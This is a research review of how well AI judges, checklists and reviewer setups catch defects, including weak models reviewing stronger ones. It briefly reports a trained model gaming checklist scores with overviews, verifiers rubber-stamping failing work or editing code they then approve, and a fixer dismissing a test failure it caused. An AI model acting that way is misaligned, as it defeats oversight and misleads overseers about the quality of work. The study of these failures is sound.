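Checklists look better when the judge's verdicts train another model. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, a 72-billion-parameter judge compared pairs of responses from a 7-billion-parameter model, which then learned to produce responses more like the winners. The paper compared training with and without checklists, using the same judge and nearly the same prompt. On InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, the small model met 78.1% of the requirements before training, 84.1% after training with checklists, and 76.1% after training without them.

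One example suggests why. A user wanted "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a string of garbage in several languages. When asked about each requirement separately, the same judge gave the translation 95.2 and the garbage 0.

Some of the benefit came from the programs that checked exact requirements. On another benchmark, FollowBench, the small model met all of a prompt's constraints 71.4% of the time before training and 75.3% after training with checklists. When it was trained with checklists but without the programs, it scored 73.8%, still above the 70.3% it scored when trained with the judge that had no checklist.

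Checklist scores were still less accurate than reward models at predicting which of two responses people had preferred. Reward models learn from human preferences to give each response a single score. On a set of difficult chat responses, the best reward model was right 89.9% of the time, compared with 80.7% for checklist scores. On safety questions, the figures were 93.0% and 71.4%. The judge was also ten times the size of the model it judged, which makes the task easier than having a weaker model judge a stronger one.

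### Agreement with experts and agreement between judges

*PaperBench*, a benchmark in which AI agents try to replicate published AI research, depends on judges that can grade thousands of small rubric items. To test such judges, *PaperBench* (2025) had people grade attempts at five papers item by item, then compared the grades of five OpenAI models with theirs. The researchers chose o3-mini, one of the smaller models, as the most cost-effective. It cost $66 per paper and had an F1 score of 0.83. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right. A perfect judge scores 1.) So a small judge can be good enough to use when experts have already broken the work into yes-or-no items. However, five papers is a small sample, and writing such a rubric takes someone who understands the paper.

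Checklists also make judges agree with each other. Li and Shi (2026), in *Never Stop Thinking*, tested whether voice assistants do better if they keep reasoning while they talk. A judge that scored overall quality found that all seven models did. A judge from a different model family read the same transcripts and found that all seven did worse. Li and Shi also had 688 yes-or-no requirements, written before any model had produced a transcript, and two AI verifiers agreed on 87.9% of these. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for luck:

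κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Li and Shi report a κ of 0.75, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 52% of items.

Two judges can agree because they make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a cheaper decision model with three language models. Some of the items came from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that physicians wrote criteria for. On the HealthBench items that the decision model got wrong, 55.8% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, about twice the 27.5% expected if the models' errors were independent. The majority verdict of the three language models never beat the best single judge.

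In the same study, judging was much harder when the criterion was a matter of degree. On ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, the best language model gave exactly the right level 29.8% of the time, compared with a reference figure of 51.4% for human raters.

### Applying a criterion and knowing the answer

A judge may get an item wrong because it applies the criterion carelessly or because it doesn't know the right answer. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to compare the judge's accuracy on questions it can and can't answer by itself. The experiments on human reviewers didn't make this comparison, but *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) did. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models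 answered all 200 questions, and experts marked the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect.

Five of the six models then judged each answer, either unaided or with an expert's reference answer. The table shows each judge's agreement (κ) with the experts.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
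| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

On questions they couldn't answer, the unaided judges agreed with the experts little more than they would have by chance. Giving them a reference answer fixed most of this problem, and the smallest judge with a reference answer did better than GPT-4o without one. So these judges could apply a criterion they could not have worked out themselves, which is the most encouraging result here for weak reviewers. But nobody has a reference answer for work that is beyond every available expert and model.

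A judge can't get around this by writing its own reference. When GPT-4o had to choose the correct answer from a pair, on questions it had failed, κ was 0.30 without a reference and 0.16 with GPT-4o's own answer as the reference. Wrong references lowered κ in general. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, average κ across the judges was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with an expert's, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had verified, and 0.21 with an expert's answer altered to be wrong. A model's answer may therefore be nearly as good a reference as an expert's, provided that a person has checked it.

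An AI judge often lacks the source material it needs to check an answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that was asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house and replied that its source passages didn't say. A judge that saw only this cautious reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge was given the passages, it pointed out that one of them had a price range.

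Giving three judges the source raised their balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of sound items accepted) from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. This is equivalent to raising Youden's J from about 0.15 to nearly 0.6. Using a more expensive judge made far less difference, even though one judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

Kumar and colleagues also varied the inputs separately. Providing the source accounted for the entire 32-point improvement in recall. Stating the requirements reduced false alarms the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. If that holds for other kinds of work, a checklist mainly stops a judge from complaining about things that don't matter, and the judge still needs the source to find real problems.

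Giving a judge more material doesn't always improve its accuracy. On news summaries, where many different versions are acceptable, adding a correct reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. Using only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of the recall, so reviewing only part of the source can work well if someone picks the right part.

### Who writes the checklist

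Some checklist items contain the answer. For the derivative of 2x² + 5x, one of Furuhashi's methods produced a question about whether the response applied the power rule correctly, and another produced one about whether it arrived at 4x + 5. A judge that knows no calculus can answer the second question by reading the response, but whoever wrote the question had to do the calculus. If the writer gets it wrong, the item misleads the judge just as a wrong reference answer would. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for a popular benchmark and found 15 wrong or inconsistent.

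Models can write reasonable checklists for ordinary tasks. Furuhashi and colleagues compared checklist items written by people with items generated by models for InFoBench, and found that more than half of the 274 items had a counterpart in the other list. The items that only people had written were mostly about format.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* tried to make checklists more complete by collecting responses of varying quality, then having a model write down all the ways they could fail. People compared 50 of these checklists with ones written from the instruction alone, and preferred the response-based checklists 56% of the time and the instruction-only ones 38%. The response-based checklists also led to better training results. But the sample responses came from models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, while the model that wrote the checklists had 72 billion. A weak reviewer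 has to check a model stronger than itself, and its sample responses may not include the mistakes that the stronger model makes.

A checklist can also have gaps that go unnoticed until a model exploits them. In early experiments, the model being trained learned to score well by giving an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers then added to every checklist a requirement that the response directly address the request.

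### Guidance that is partly wrong

Ideally, a weak reviewer with an imperfect procedure would follow the good steps and ignore the bad ones. *Thinking Outside the Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this, though on tasks such as mathematics, coding and web search rather than judging. Three recent models each did four kinds of task under five conditions: no guidance, good guidance, misleading guidance, good guidance that stopped partway, and good guidance that became misleading partway.

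Good guidance helped in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and misleading guidance hurt in all 12. In 10 of the 12, models did worse when the guidance turned bad than when it stopped. The difference was largest in mathematics for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which solved 80.0% of problems when the guidance stopped and 43.3% when it turned bad.

Comparing mixed guidance with no guidance is more useful for someone deciding whether to use a doubtful checklist. In the published scores, mixed guidance was worse than none in six combinations, equal in three, and better in three, all of them in tool use. Many of these differences amount to only one or two tasks, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

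Training a small model to resist bad guidance also stopped it from benefiting from good guidance. After the model practised solving mathematics problems despite misleading steps, bad guidance lowered its score by 6.7 points instead of 20.0. But good guidance, which had raised its score by 13.3 points, now lowered it by 3.3. The model seems to have learned to resist guidance in general. Further training with rewards for correct answers restored about half of the benefit of good guidance, but also most of the harm from bad guidance.

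### Telling the reviewer to find everything

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple instruction, to look harder, on 174 real code changes, each of which had introduced a defect that developers later fixed. One reviewer read each change once. The other went back over its own review, with instructions to look for defects it had missed. Another model sorted the comments into those that identified the known defect, other valid suggestions, and noise, meaning comments that were wrong, irrelevant or trivial.

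| Reviewer | Known defects found | Share of comments that were noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 27% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2, told to look again | 33% | 34% |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 18% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to look again | 28% | 52% |

The weaker model, GPT-5-mini, gained more from reviewing the changes again, as the instructions view predicts, and caught up with a single pass by the stronger model, GPT-5.2. But based on the published rates, GPT-5-mini produced about 35 extra noisy comments for each extra defect it found, compared with about 16 for GPT-5.2. Every change in the test contained a defect, so the results don't show how often either model would object to a sound change.

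When Kumar and colleagues made a judge support every complaint by citing a numbered sentence of the source, false alarms fell by only 14%, from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. A judge can cite a real sentence and still misread it, so a citation is weaker evidence than an input that crashes a program.

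## Do reviewers with separate roles find different defects?

A second reviewer is worth having only for the defects that the first one misses. Overlap measures how far two reviewers repeat each other:

Overlap = defects found by both ÷ defects found by either

Statisticians call this the Jaccard index. If each reviewer has recall r, their two lists add up to 2r, but that counts the shared defects twice. The share of defects that at least one of them finds is therefore:

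Joint recall = 2r ÷ (1 + overlap)

For two reviewers who each find half of the defects, this gives:

| Reviewers | Overlap | Joint recall |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 50% |
| More alike than chance | 0.41 | 71% |
| Independent | 1/3 | 75% |
| Nothing in common | 0 | 100% |

Independent reviewers still find some of the same defects. If two reviewers each find a share r of all defects, their overlap, meaning the share of defects found by either that both found, is expected to be r ÷ (2 − r). Two reviewers who each find a quarter of the defects would overlap by only 14%, so a low overlap may just mean that both reviewers are poor.

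Without separate roles, reviewers tend to find the same defects more often than chance would predict, since some defects are easier for everyone to find. Separate roles are meant to reduce this overlap, but they can also lower r. In the earlier model of two readers, the pair with the least overlap found the fewest defects.

### Human readers with different perspectives

Perspective-based reading assumes that a user, a designer and a tester will notice different things. *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) tested this on 30 master's students at Lund University, ten for each perspective. Half of each group read the requirements for a cash machine and half read those for a parking garage, both from the NASA experiment.

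The perspective a student read from had no significant effect on which defects they found (p = 0.65 for the cash machine document and 0.91 for the garage document), although testers and users were meant to find different ones. It also had no significant effect on recall or defects found per hour. The students found 24 defects in each document, ten of which were found by readers from all three perspectives.

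A test on so few readers could miss a real difference, although Regnell and colleagues simulated the experiment and concluded that 30 readers were enough to detect fairly small ones. They also published how many readers from each perspective found each defect. From those counts one can work out what an average pair of readers would find:

| Document | One reader | Two with the same perspective | Two with different perspectives |
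|---|---|---|---|
| Parking garage | 23.3% | 37.7% | 37.9% |
| Cash machine | 23.9% | 39.5% | 40.0% |

A second reader adds about 15 points either way. Giving that reader a different perspective adds half a point at most.

Assigning perspectives could still help reviewers find more defects, even if it doesn't lead them to different ones. Regnell and colleagues describe an experiment at Kaiserslautern in which readers with assigned perspectives found significantly more defects than unstructured readers, both individually and in simulated teams. But the three perspectives did not differ significantly on any of five classes of defect. Perhaps readers benefit from having a specific task to do with the document, and it matters less whether their tasks differ.

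The 1995 NASA results support the same conclusion. On the generic documents, perspectives raised the recall of three-person teams by 14 points. If the three readers were independent, the improvement in individual readers alone would raise a team's recall from 57% to 69%, or 12 points. Differences between the perspectives would then explain only about 2 points.

*PBR vs. checklist* (2006) provides some evidence on the other side. In this replication, several teams inspected the same requirements. Perspective readers were significantly more effective than checklist readers, and the defects their teams found overlapped less. Readers who find more defects should overlap more by chance, so the lower overlap is probably real. But a shared checklist may itself push readers towards the same defects. The Lund counts allow a fairer test of separate roles, comparing mixed teams with teams whose members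 all use the same perspective.

*Assessing defect detection performance of interacting teams in object-oriented design inspection* (2004) reports no significant difference between perspective and checklist teams in an experiment with 54 undergraduates. Teams that met found fewer defects than teams whose lists the researchers merged without a meeting, but they also reported fewer false positives, which the earlier figures on meetings left out.

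Most systems of AI reviewers merge the reviewers' lists of defects, so false alarms should be monitored. Suppose two independent reviewers each find half of the defects and each wrongly object to 10% of sound work. If either can stop a change, recall rises to 75%, but the false alarm rate rises to 19%. The less the reviewers' objections overlap, the more sound work they will object to between them.

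### One AI reviewer or many specialists

Developers of AI reviewers often give each agent its own specialty. Hydra Reviewer, for example, has 18 agents, one for each aspect of code quality, such as security, performance or naming. Another model then filters and summarises their comments.

Li, Dam and Ahmed (*When Single Agent Is Enough*, 2026) compared that system with a single agent given the 18 sets of instructions in one prompt. They also built two systems that could use software tools, such as a defect predictor and a style checker. In one, each agent had a single specialist tool and decided when to hand over to another agent, while in the other, one agent had all the tools. All four systems reviewed the same 328 changes to Java programs.

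| System | Fully accurate reviews | Reviews asking for a change to the code | Tokens per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 specialists | 48.6% | 89.3% | 47,222 |
| One agent, merged instructions | 55.8% | 94.7% | 1,610 |
| Specialists with one tool each | 74.9% | 79.6% | 35,031 |
| One agent with all the tools | 63.6% | 97.8% | 3,667 |

The 18 specialists did worse than the single agent on both measures and used 29 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which determine most of the cost). With tools, the specialists were fully accurate more often, but a fifth of their reviews asked for no change to the code.

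Neither measure is recall, which specialists are supposed to improve. The closest substitute is a test in which another model revised each change to follow the review, and judges counted the remaining problems. Code revised on the advice of the 18 specialists had significantly more problems in 15 of the 18 aspects. For the two systems with tools, the revised code was of similar quality.

All the judges were AI models. When two experienced developers counted the problems in 100 changes, their counts correlated with the judges' at 0.40 to 0.68, depending on the aspect, so the judges were informative but noisy. The reviewers all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A current model would probably be better at handling 18 sets of instructions at once, which would help the single agent, but it might also be a better specialist.

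CodeX-Verify, a program that checks code with four agents, shows how easily an average can flatter specialists. The agents follow fixed rules and cover correctness, security, performance and style. In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, average accuracy rose from 32.8% with one agent to 72.4% with all four, and the paper presented this as proof that the agents complemented each other. But the correctness agent scored 75.9% by itself. The published scores for all 15 combinations show what happened:

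| Number of agents | Average of all combinations | Combinations that include the correctness agent | Average of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.8% | 1 of 4 | 75.9% |
| 2 | 47.7% | 3 of 6 | 74.7% |
| 3 | 61.2% | 3 of 4 | 73.6% |
| 4 | 72.4% | 1 of 1 | 72.4% |

The overall average rose because larger teams were more likely to include the one agent that worked. Teams with that agent did slightly worse on average than the agent alone, although with only 29 test samples the difference could be due to chance.

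The latest version, retitled *Do Specialist Agents Help Code Verifiers?* (Rajan, 2025), reaches the opposite conclusion. It replaces the old samples with code that researchers had labelled by running tests, including 164 pairs of defective and corrected functions and 300 changes that AI agents had made to real projects. CodeX-Verify gave the defective function and its corrected version the same score in 97% of the pairs. The old samples were a poor test. In 60 of the 99, a comment in the code stated the defect, and a program that always answered "buggy" would have scored 71.7%, compared with 68.7% for CodeX-Verify.

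Rajan also tried the idea with AI models in place of fixed rules. He measured AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen working change above a randomly chosen failing one, so guessing gives 0.5. A single judge scored 0.89 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.83 with the smaller Haiku 5.5. Some of this was memory, since the judges often cited the fix that the project had actually adopted. Splitting the judge into four specialists gave no measurable improvement under any of five ways of combining their verdicts. Averaging three runs of the single judge worked better than averaging the four specialists' scores, and cost less.

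The specialists failed to help because they mostly repeated each other. Once the correctness specialist had given its verdict, the other three added 0.030 bits of information about whether the change worked, where one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question with even odds. If the specialists' verdicts had been related only through whether the change worked, the other three would have added 0.268 bits, about nine times as much. A model told to focus on security seems to find much the same problems as the same model told to focus on correctness, at least when the question is whether the code passes its tests. A security or style specialist has little chance to help with that question, so the result doesn't rule out using specialists to find defects that tests don't cover.

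Making reviewers argue may work better than giving them different topics. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a workshop paper in which three agents that had to disagree did better than a five-agent system on three benchmarks. This is encouraging, but it compares two teams, so it doesn't show whether either is worth its cost over a single good reviewer.

### A second reviewer from a different model

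If copies of a model find the same defects despite different instructions, a different model might find others. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work in Korean (code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and then planted five defects in each, 150 in all. Claude and three models from other developers reviewed them in 900 sessions under ten conditions.

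In the main comparison, every team had two reviews. Each reviewer saw only the finished work, not the original request or the conversation that produced it.

| Reviewers | Planted defects found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 52.4% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 56.7% |

The mixed pair, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review, beat two Claude reviews by 14 points (p = 0.006). This comparison doesn't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better one, because the GPT-5.4 review alone found 64 defects, as many as the two Claude reviews together.

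This advantage is much smaller when the mixed pair is compared with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces where both GPT-5.4 reviews succeeded, the mixed pair was only 4.1 points better, which could be chance (p = 0.18). To tell whether the gain comes from using different models or from adding a more able one, an experimenter would need to pair Claude with a model that finds no more defects than Claude when each works alone. Song proposes varying the author, the reviewer and the context independently.

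The overlap figures suggest that different models find somewhat different defects. Two Claude reviews of the same work shared 52% of their finds on average, and two GPT-5.4 reviews shared 59%, while a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review shared 46%. In the main comparison, Claude found 56 defects and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 different defects, 56.7% of the total, and 35 of those 85 (41%) were found by both. Independent reviewers with the same recall would have overlapped by 25% and found 64% of the defects together, so even models from rival companies missed many of the same defects.

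A different reviewer also has to find enough defects to be useful. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest model, overlapped least with Claude, at 36.5%, but it found only 20% of the defects, compared with Claude's average of 27%. With the sum of their recalls in place of 2r in the formula, Claude and Flash together would find roughly 35% of the defects, about the same as two Claude reviews (36%).

The exact figures may be unreliable. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 defects, and the main comparison uses the best run. In that run, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, but the program that matched reports to planted defects relied partly on Korean keywords. The program may have missed some defects that Claude found, which would exaggerate the benefit of adding GPT-5.4.

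Reviewers from other developers also raised false alarms of their own. In 136 cases, about 7% of their false alarms, they objected that a feature or tool mentioned in the work did not exist, possibly because it was missing from their training data. A developer can usually dismiss such a complaint quickly by looking up the feature or tool.

Evidence from tasks other than review also gives little reason to expect models' errors to be independent. Song cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues (2025) of more than 350 models, largely on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models, which a developer would most want as second reviewers, had more strongly correlated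 errors.

Programs written by different models also share failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 AI-written programs on a million random inputs each. Letting three programs vote reduced failures on average, but some remained because programs failed on the same inputs.

### Verifiers in a working team

Roles can also divide a whole job, with one agent doing the work and another approving it. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of three agents. A planner reads the full requirements and briefs an executor, the executor writes the code, and a verifier checks the result against the requirements. Operating-system permissions limit what each agent can read and change. A program then grades the submission, so the researchers could compare its grade with the verifier's verdict.

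When verifiers gave a verdict, they approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed the grader, so their recall of defective submissions was about half. They wrongly rejected fewer than 19% of the passing submissions. Their verdicts were therefore considerably better than random, but a team that relied on them would release a lot of defective work.

In 942 runs the verifier gave no verdict. If a missing verdict counts as a rejection, the share of failing submissions approved drops to 22.3%. This is the right figure for a team that releases nothing without explicit approval. But such a team would also hold back sound work that received no verdict, which would raise its false alarm rate.

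GPT-5.4 Mini approved 36% of failing submissions, Claude Haiku 4.5 60%, and Gemini 3 Flash 77%. Kim and colleagues examined 384 wrong approvals and found that Haiku often approved work without looking at the executor's evidence. Gemini tended to repeat the executor's claim that it had finished, which looks like anchoring.

Removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points in a test on 155 tasks. But Gemini 3 Flash played every role in that test, and it was the most lenient verifier of the three models, so a stricter verifier might have helped.

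Teams passed about as many tasks when instructions alone assigned the roles as when permissions enforced them. But verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times without enforcement, compared with 72 times with it. A verifier that rewrites the code ends up approving its own work, and a developer who looks only at the pass rate won't notice.

Overall, full teams scored only half a point higher than a single agent with access to everything, a difference that could be chance. They did 15.7 points better on the fifth of tasks where the single agent had scored lowest and 8.8 points better on the next fifth, but 6.8 to 10.1 points worse on the rest. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help on hard tasks and hurt on easy ones. Some of this pattern is probably luck, because Kim and colleagues sorted the tasks by the single agent's score. The bottom group therefore includes tasks where that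 agent was unlucky, and the top group includes tasks where it was lucky. A second attempt, even by the same agent, would tend to score higher on the bottom group and lower on the top one. Sorting the tasks by a separate run of the single agent would show how much of the benefit on hard tasks is real.

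## Does a weaker model's review improve a stronger model's work?

Most of the AI reviewers described so far were about as capable as the author, or nobody had measured which of the two was better at the task. Zhang and Shrestha first measured how capable each model was, then varied the gap between author and reviewer. They had 12 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, work alone on 6,733 questions in mathematics, general knowledge, programming and reasoning. They then chose 12 pairs of models in each subject, with capability gaps from 0.5 to 39.6 points, and tested each of the 48 pairs twice, swapping the author and reviewer. In each of these 96 setups, the author wrote a solution. The reviewer read the question and the solution, then returned a final answer, which could be the author's or a correction. Programs graded every answer.

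### Two ways to measure the gain

Zhang and Shrestha compare the final answers with two baselines:

Gain over the author = accuracy of the final answers − accuracy of the author alone

Gain over the stronger model = accuracy of the final answers − accuracy of the stronger model alone

When the stronger model reviews, the two differ by exactly the capability gap:

Gain over the author = capability gap + gain over the stronger model

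In the mathematics example from the first section, Llama-3.1-8B alone solved 40.9% of the problems correctly and Qwen3-8B alone solved 80.6%, a gap of 39.6 points when calculated from the unrounded scores. When Qwen reviewed Llama's solutions, the final accuracy was 6.4 points below Qwen's accuracy alone, so the gain over Llama was 39.6 − 6.4 = 33.2 points. If Qwen had ignored Llama's solutions and solved every problem itself, the gain would have been 39.6 points.

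A weaker reviewer can't look good in this way, because the two gains are then the same number.

### What weaker reviewers did to the answers

On average, weaker reviewers lowered the author's accuracy by 1.6 points. They made the answers significantly worse in 22 of 48 directions and significantly better in 8, with no clear difference in the other 18. All eight improvements were in mathematics or general knowledge. Programming had the largest average loss, 4.0 points, and no significant improvements. When Llama-3.2-3B reviewed Qwen3-8B's programs, accuracy fell by 12 points.

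The table shows where the average loss came from. Each figure is a percentage of all questions.

| Who was right alone | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 40.4 | 1.9 |
| Only the author | 15.7 | 2.5 |
| Only the weaker reviewer | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| Neither | 1.4 | 30.6 |

The author was wrong on 39.5% of the questions, and the reviewer corrected 2.8 points of that, or 7.1% of the wrong answers. The author was right on 60.5%, and the reviewer spoiled 4.4 points of that, or 7.3% of the right answers. So the reviewers were about as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one, and there were more right answers to spoil:

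Change = (share wrong × share of those corrected) − (share right × share of those spoiled)

= (39.5% × 7.1%) − (60.5% × 7.3%) = −1.6 points

The reviewers may still have been able to tell right answers from wrong ones. A reviewer that correctly suspects that an answer is wrong but replaces it with another wrong answer gets no credit here, although its suspicion would have been a useful warning.

Larger gaps led to worse results. Of the 13 directions with a gap of at least 14 points, 10 ended significantly below the author, compared with 12 of the other 35. The far-apart pairs did worse because they had about twice as many questions that only the author could answer (30% of the total instead of 14%), and so more right answers to lose. The rate of damage on those questions was similar, with the final answer staying right 87% of the time in the far-apart pairs and 84% of the time in the closer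 ones.

A small gap did not guarantee success either. Among the 26 directions with a gap below 8 points, 7 improved on the author and 7 did significant harm. A weak reviewer seems to succeed mostly by leaving the author's correct answers alone. The reviewers in both groups contributed correct answers of their own about equally often, but on questions that only the author could answer, the successful reviewers left the author's answer right 92% of the time, compared with 72% for the harmful ones.

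### Anchoring

On questions that only the weaker reviewer could answer, the final answer was right 17% of the time, averaged over the pairs. When reviewers gave up a right answer, they usually switched to the author's wrong one. Stronger reviewers also did this, but less often, and kept their right answer 40% of the time.

Reading another model's answer, rather than simply taking a second pass, causes reviewers to drop right answers. Zhang and Shrestha tested this by having reviewers read their own earlier solution instead of the other model's. The reviewers then kept 99.8% of these right answers in mathematics and 91% in general knowledge. The same reviewers kept only 65% and 44% when they read the other model's solution.

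The wording of the prompt doesn't explain it either. The standard prompt told reviewers to retain a correct solution, which makes the author's answer the default. In four directions, Zhang and Shrestha instead told the reviewer to commit to its own answer before reading the author's. The reviewers kept 55% of the right answers that only they had, compared with 61% under the standard prompt. But the author's solution was already in the input, and when reviewers committed to a different answer from the one they had given alone, it matched the author's more than half the time. Anyone who wants an independent answer from a model should therefore withhold the author's solution until the model has answered.

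Anchoring also limits the harm a weak reviewer can do, though. If the reviewer ignored the author's answers and substituted its own, accuracy would fall to the reviewer's own level. Approving everything would leave accuracy unchanged, which is better than the average loss of 1.6 points.

Two features of these experiments limit what they show about structured review. First, the reviewers had no checklist. The programming prompt mentioned edge cases and library functions but didn't require the reviewer to answer a question about each. Second, the reviewers mostly worked without extended reasoning, in which a model thinks at length before answering. When Zhang and Shrestha turned this on for Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems, its own score rose from 414 to 482. When it reviewed the weaker Llama's answers, it kept 93% of the right answers that only it had, up from 77%. When it reviewed Qwen3-32B's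 answers, it still lost 21 of the 64 right answers that only it had, and in 14 of those cases it switched to the larger model's wrong answer. It did so even though it was probably the more accurate of the two, since Qwen3-32B had answered without extended reasoning.

### A weaker reviewer that can rewrite the work

The open models are small by current standards. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two much more capable models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 116 recent programming contest problems. Alone, Claude solved 91.4% and GPT-5.5 solved 71.6%. The reviewer read the problem and the program, could not run anything, and had to return a complete program.

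| Author | Reviewer | Before | After | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

The weaker reviewer made the work worse by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons). The stronger reviewer improved the work a great deal, but the result still scored slightly below what that reviewer scored alone, as in most of Zhang and Shrestha's pairs.

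GPT-5.5 did better than guessing when it reviewed Claude's programs. It repaired 3 of the 10 failing programs (30%) and broke 13 of the 106 working ones (12%), so it was about two and a half times as likely to repair a failing program as to break a working one. But because Claude had 10.6 working programs for every failing one, that ratio had to exceed 10.6 for the review to help. The required ratio rises steeply as the author improves. If the author is right 99% of the time, any reviewer who can rewrite the work must be more than 99 times as likely to repair a failure as to break a success.

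GPT-5.5 may have seemed weaker partly because it worked too quickly. Working alone, it took 38.5 seconds per problem, compared with Claude's 86.2, and it gained 12.9 points by reviewing its own work. Xiang and colleagues suspect that Claude had already done most of its checking while writing, which left a reviewer little to find. The prompt also encouraged unnecessary changes, because its instructions were to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs and to provide "an improved version" of anything not correct. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed the tests.

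If GPT-5.5 had only been allowed to flag programs, and had flagged the 16 whose outcome it changed, someone would have had to dismiss 13 false alarms to find 3 real defects. That would have been tedious, but the review would not have broken any working programs. Xiang and colleagues suggest a milder version of this, in which the reviewer first decides whether to intervene.

*How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), from the AI company Imbue, reports experiments that separated reviewing from editing. Claude Opus wrote fixes for real software projects, a reviewing tool commented on them, and a third agent acted on the comments. In one example, Opus had correctly fixed how a web browser reads colours, and the reviewing tool reasonably requested more tests. Claude Sonnet, the weaker model, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding code. An existing test then failed, and Sonnet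 treated the failure as unrelated to its change.

So a valid comment can still damage the code if a weaker model carries it out. More explanation from the reviewer made the problem worse. With the reviewer's full analysis instead of a summary, Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines instead of 19, while Opus changed 11 instead of 9. On one task, Sonnet changed four lines after receiving the summary, and the score stayed at 16 of 17 tests. After receiving the full analysis, it restructured eight files and the score fell to 8.

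Any one-sentence instruction that let Sonnet skip issues it wasn't confident about removed the worst failures. These experiments were small and published on a company's blog, and review did not significantly change the average score. They also tested a weak model as a fixer rather than as a reviewer, but they support leaving repairs to the stronger model.

### Weak critics with a strong author

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, tested a setup in which a strong model answers, a weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The critic doesn't need to know the right answer. It may be enough to point out a missing condition or a boundary case that needs checking.

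Answers revised after a weaker model's review were more accurate on all three tests. When a model about a quarter of Phi-4's size critiqued its answers, Phi-4's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a critic that could solve 40% of them raised Qwen3-8B's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, with both models using extended reasoning. Only the gain on IFEval is large, since the others amount to about three questions on GPQA and two mathematics problems.

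Jin and colleagues didn't test having the author model revise without a critique, so it's unclear how much the critic contributed. Another of their comparisons gives some indication. They generated 16 answers per question and counted the question as solved if any was right, then swapped the critiques around. The "worst" critique is one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, if there was one.

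| Answers | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Revised after the critique of that answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Revised after a random critique of the same question | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Revised after the worst critique | 83.3% | 88.0% |

On IFEval, the worst critiques still produced 10 of the 13 points of improvement, so most of the benefit there probably comes from having a second attempt, perhaps with a reminder to check the instructions. On GPQA, the worst critiques removed the whole gain, so the content of the critique mattered. A strong author doesn't reliably ignore bad advice, and neither did the models in the earlier experiment on misleading guidance.

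Jin and colleagues also used critiques for training. In each round, the strong model answers, receives critiques and revises. The method then trains the model to respond without a critique the way it does when given a good one. Accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 science questions kept out of training, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell to 39.3% by the last round.

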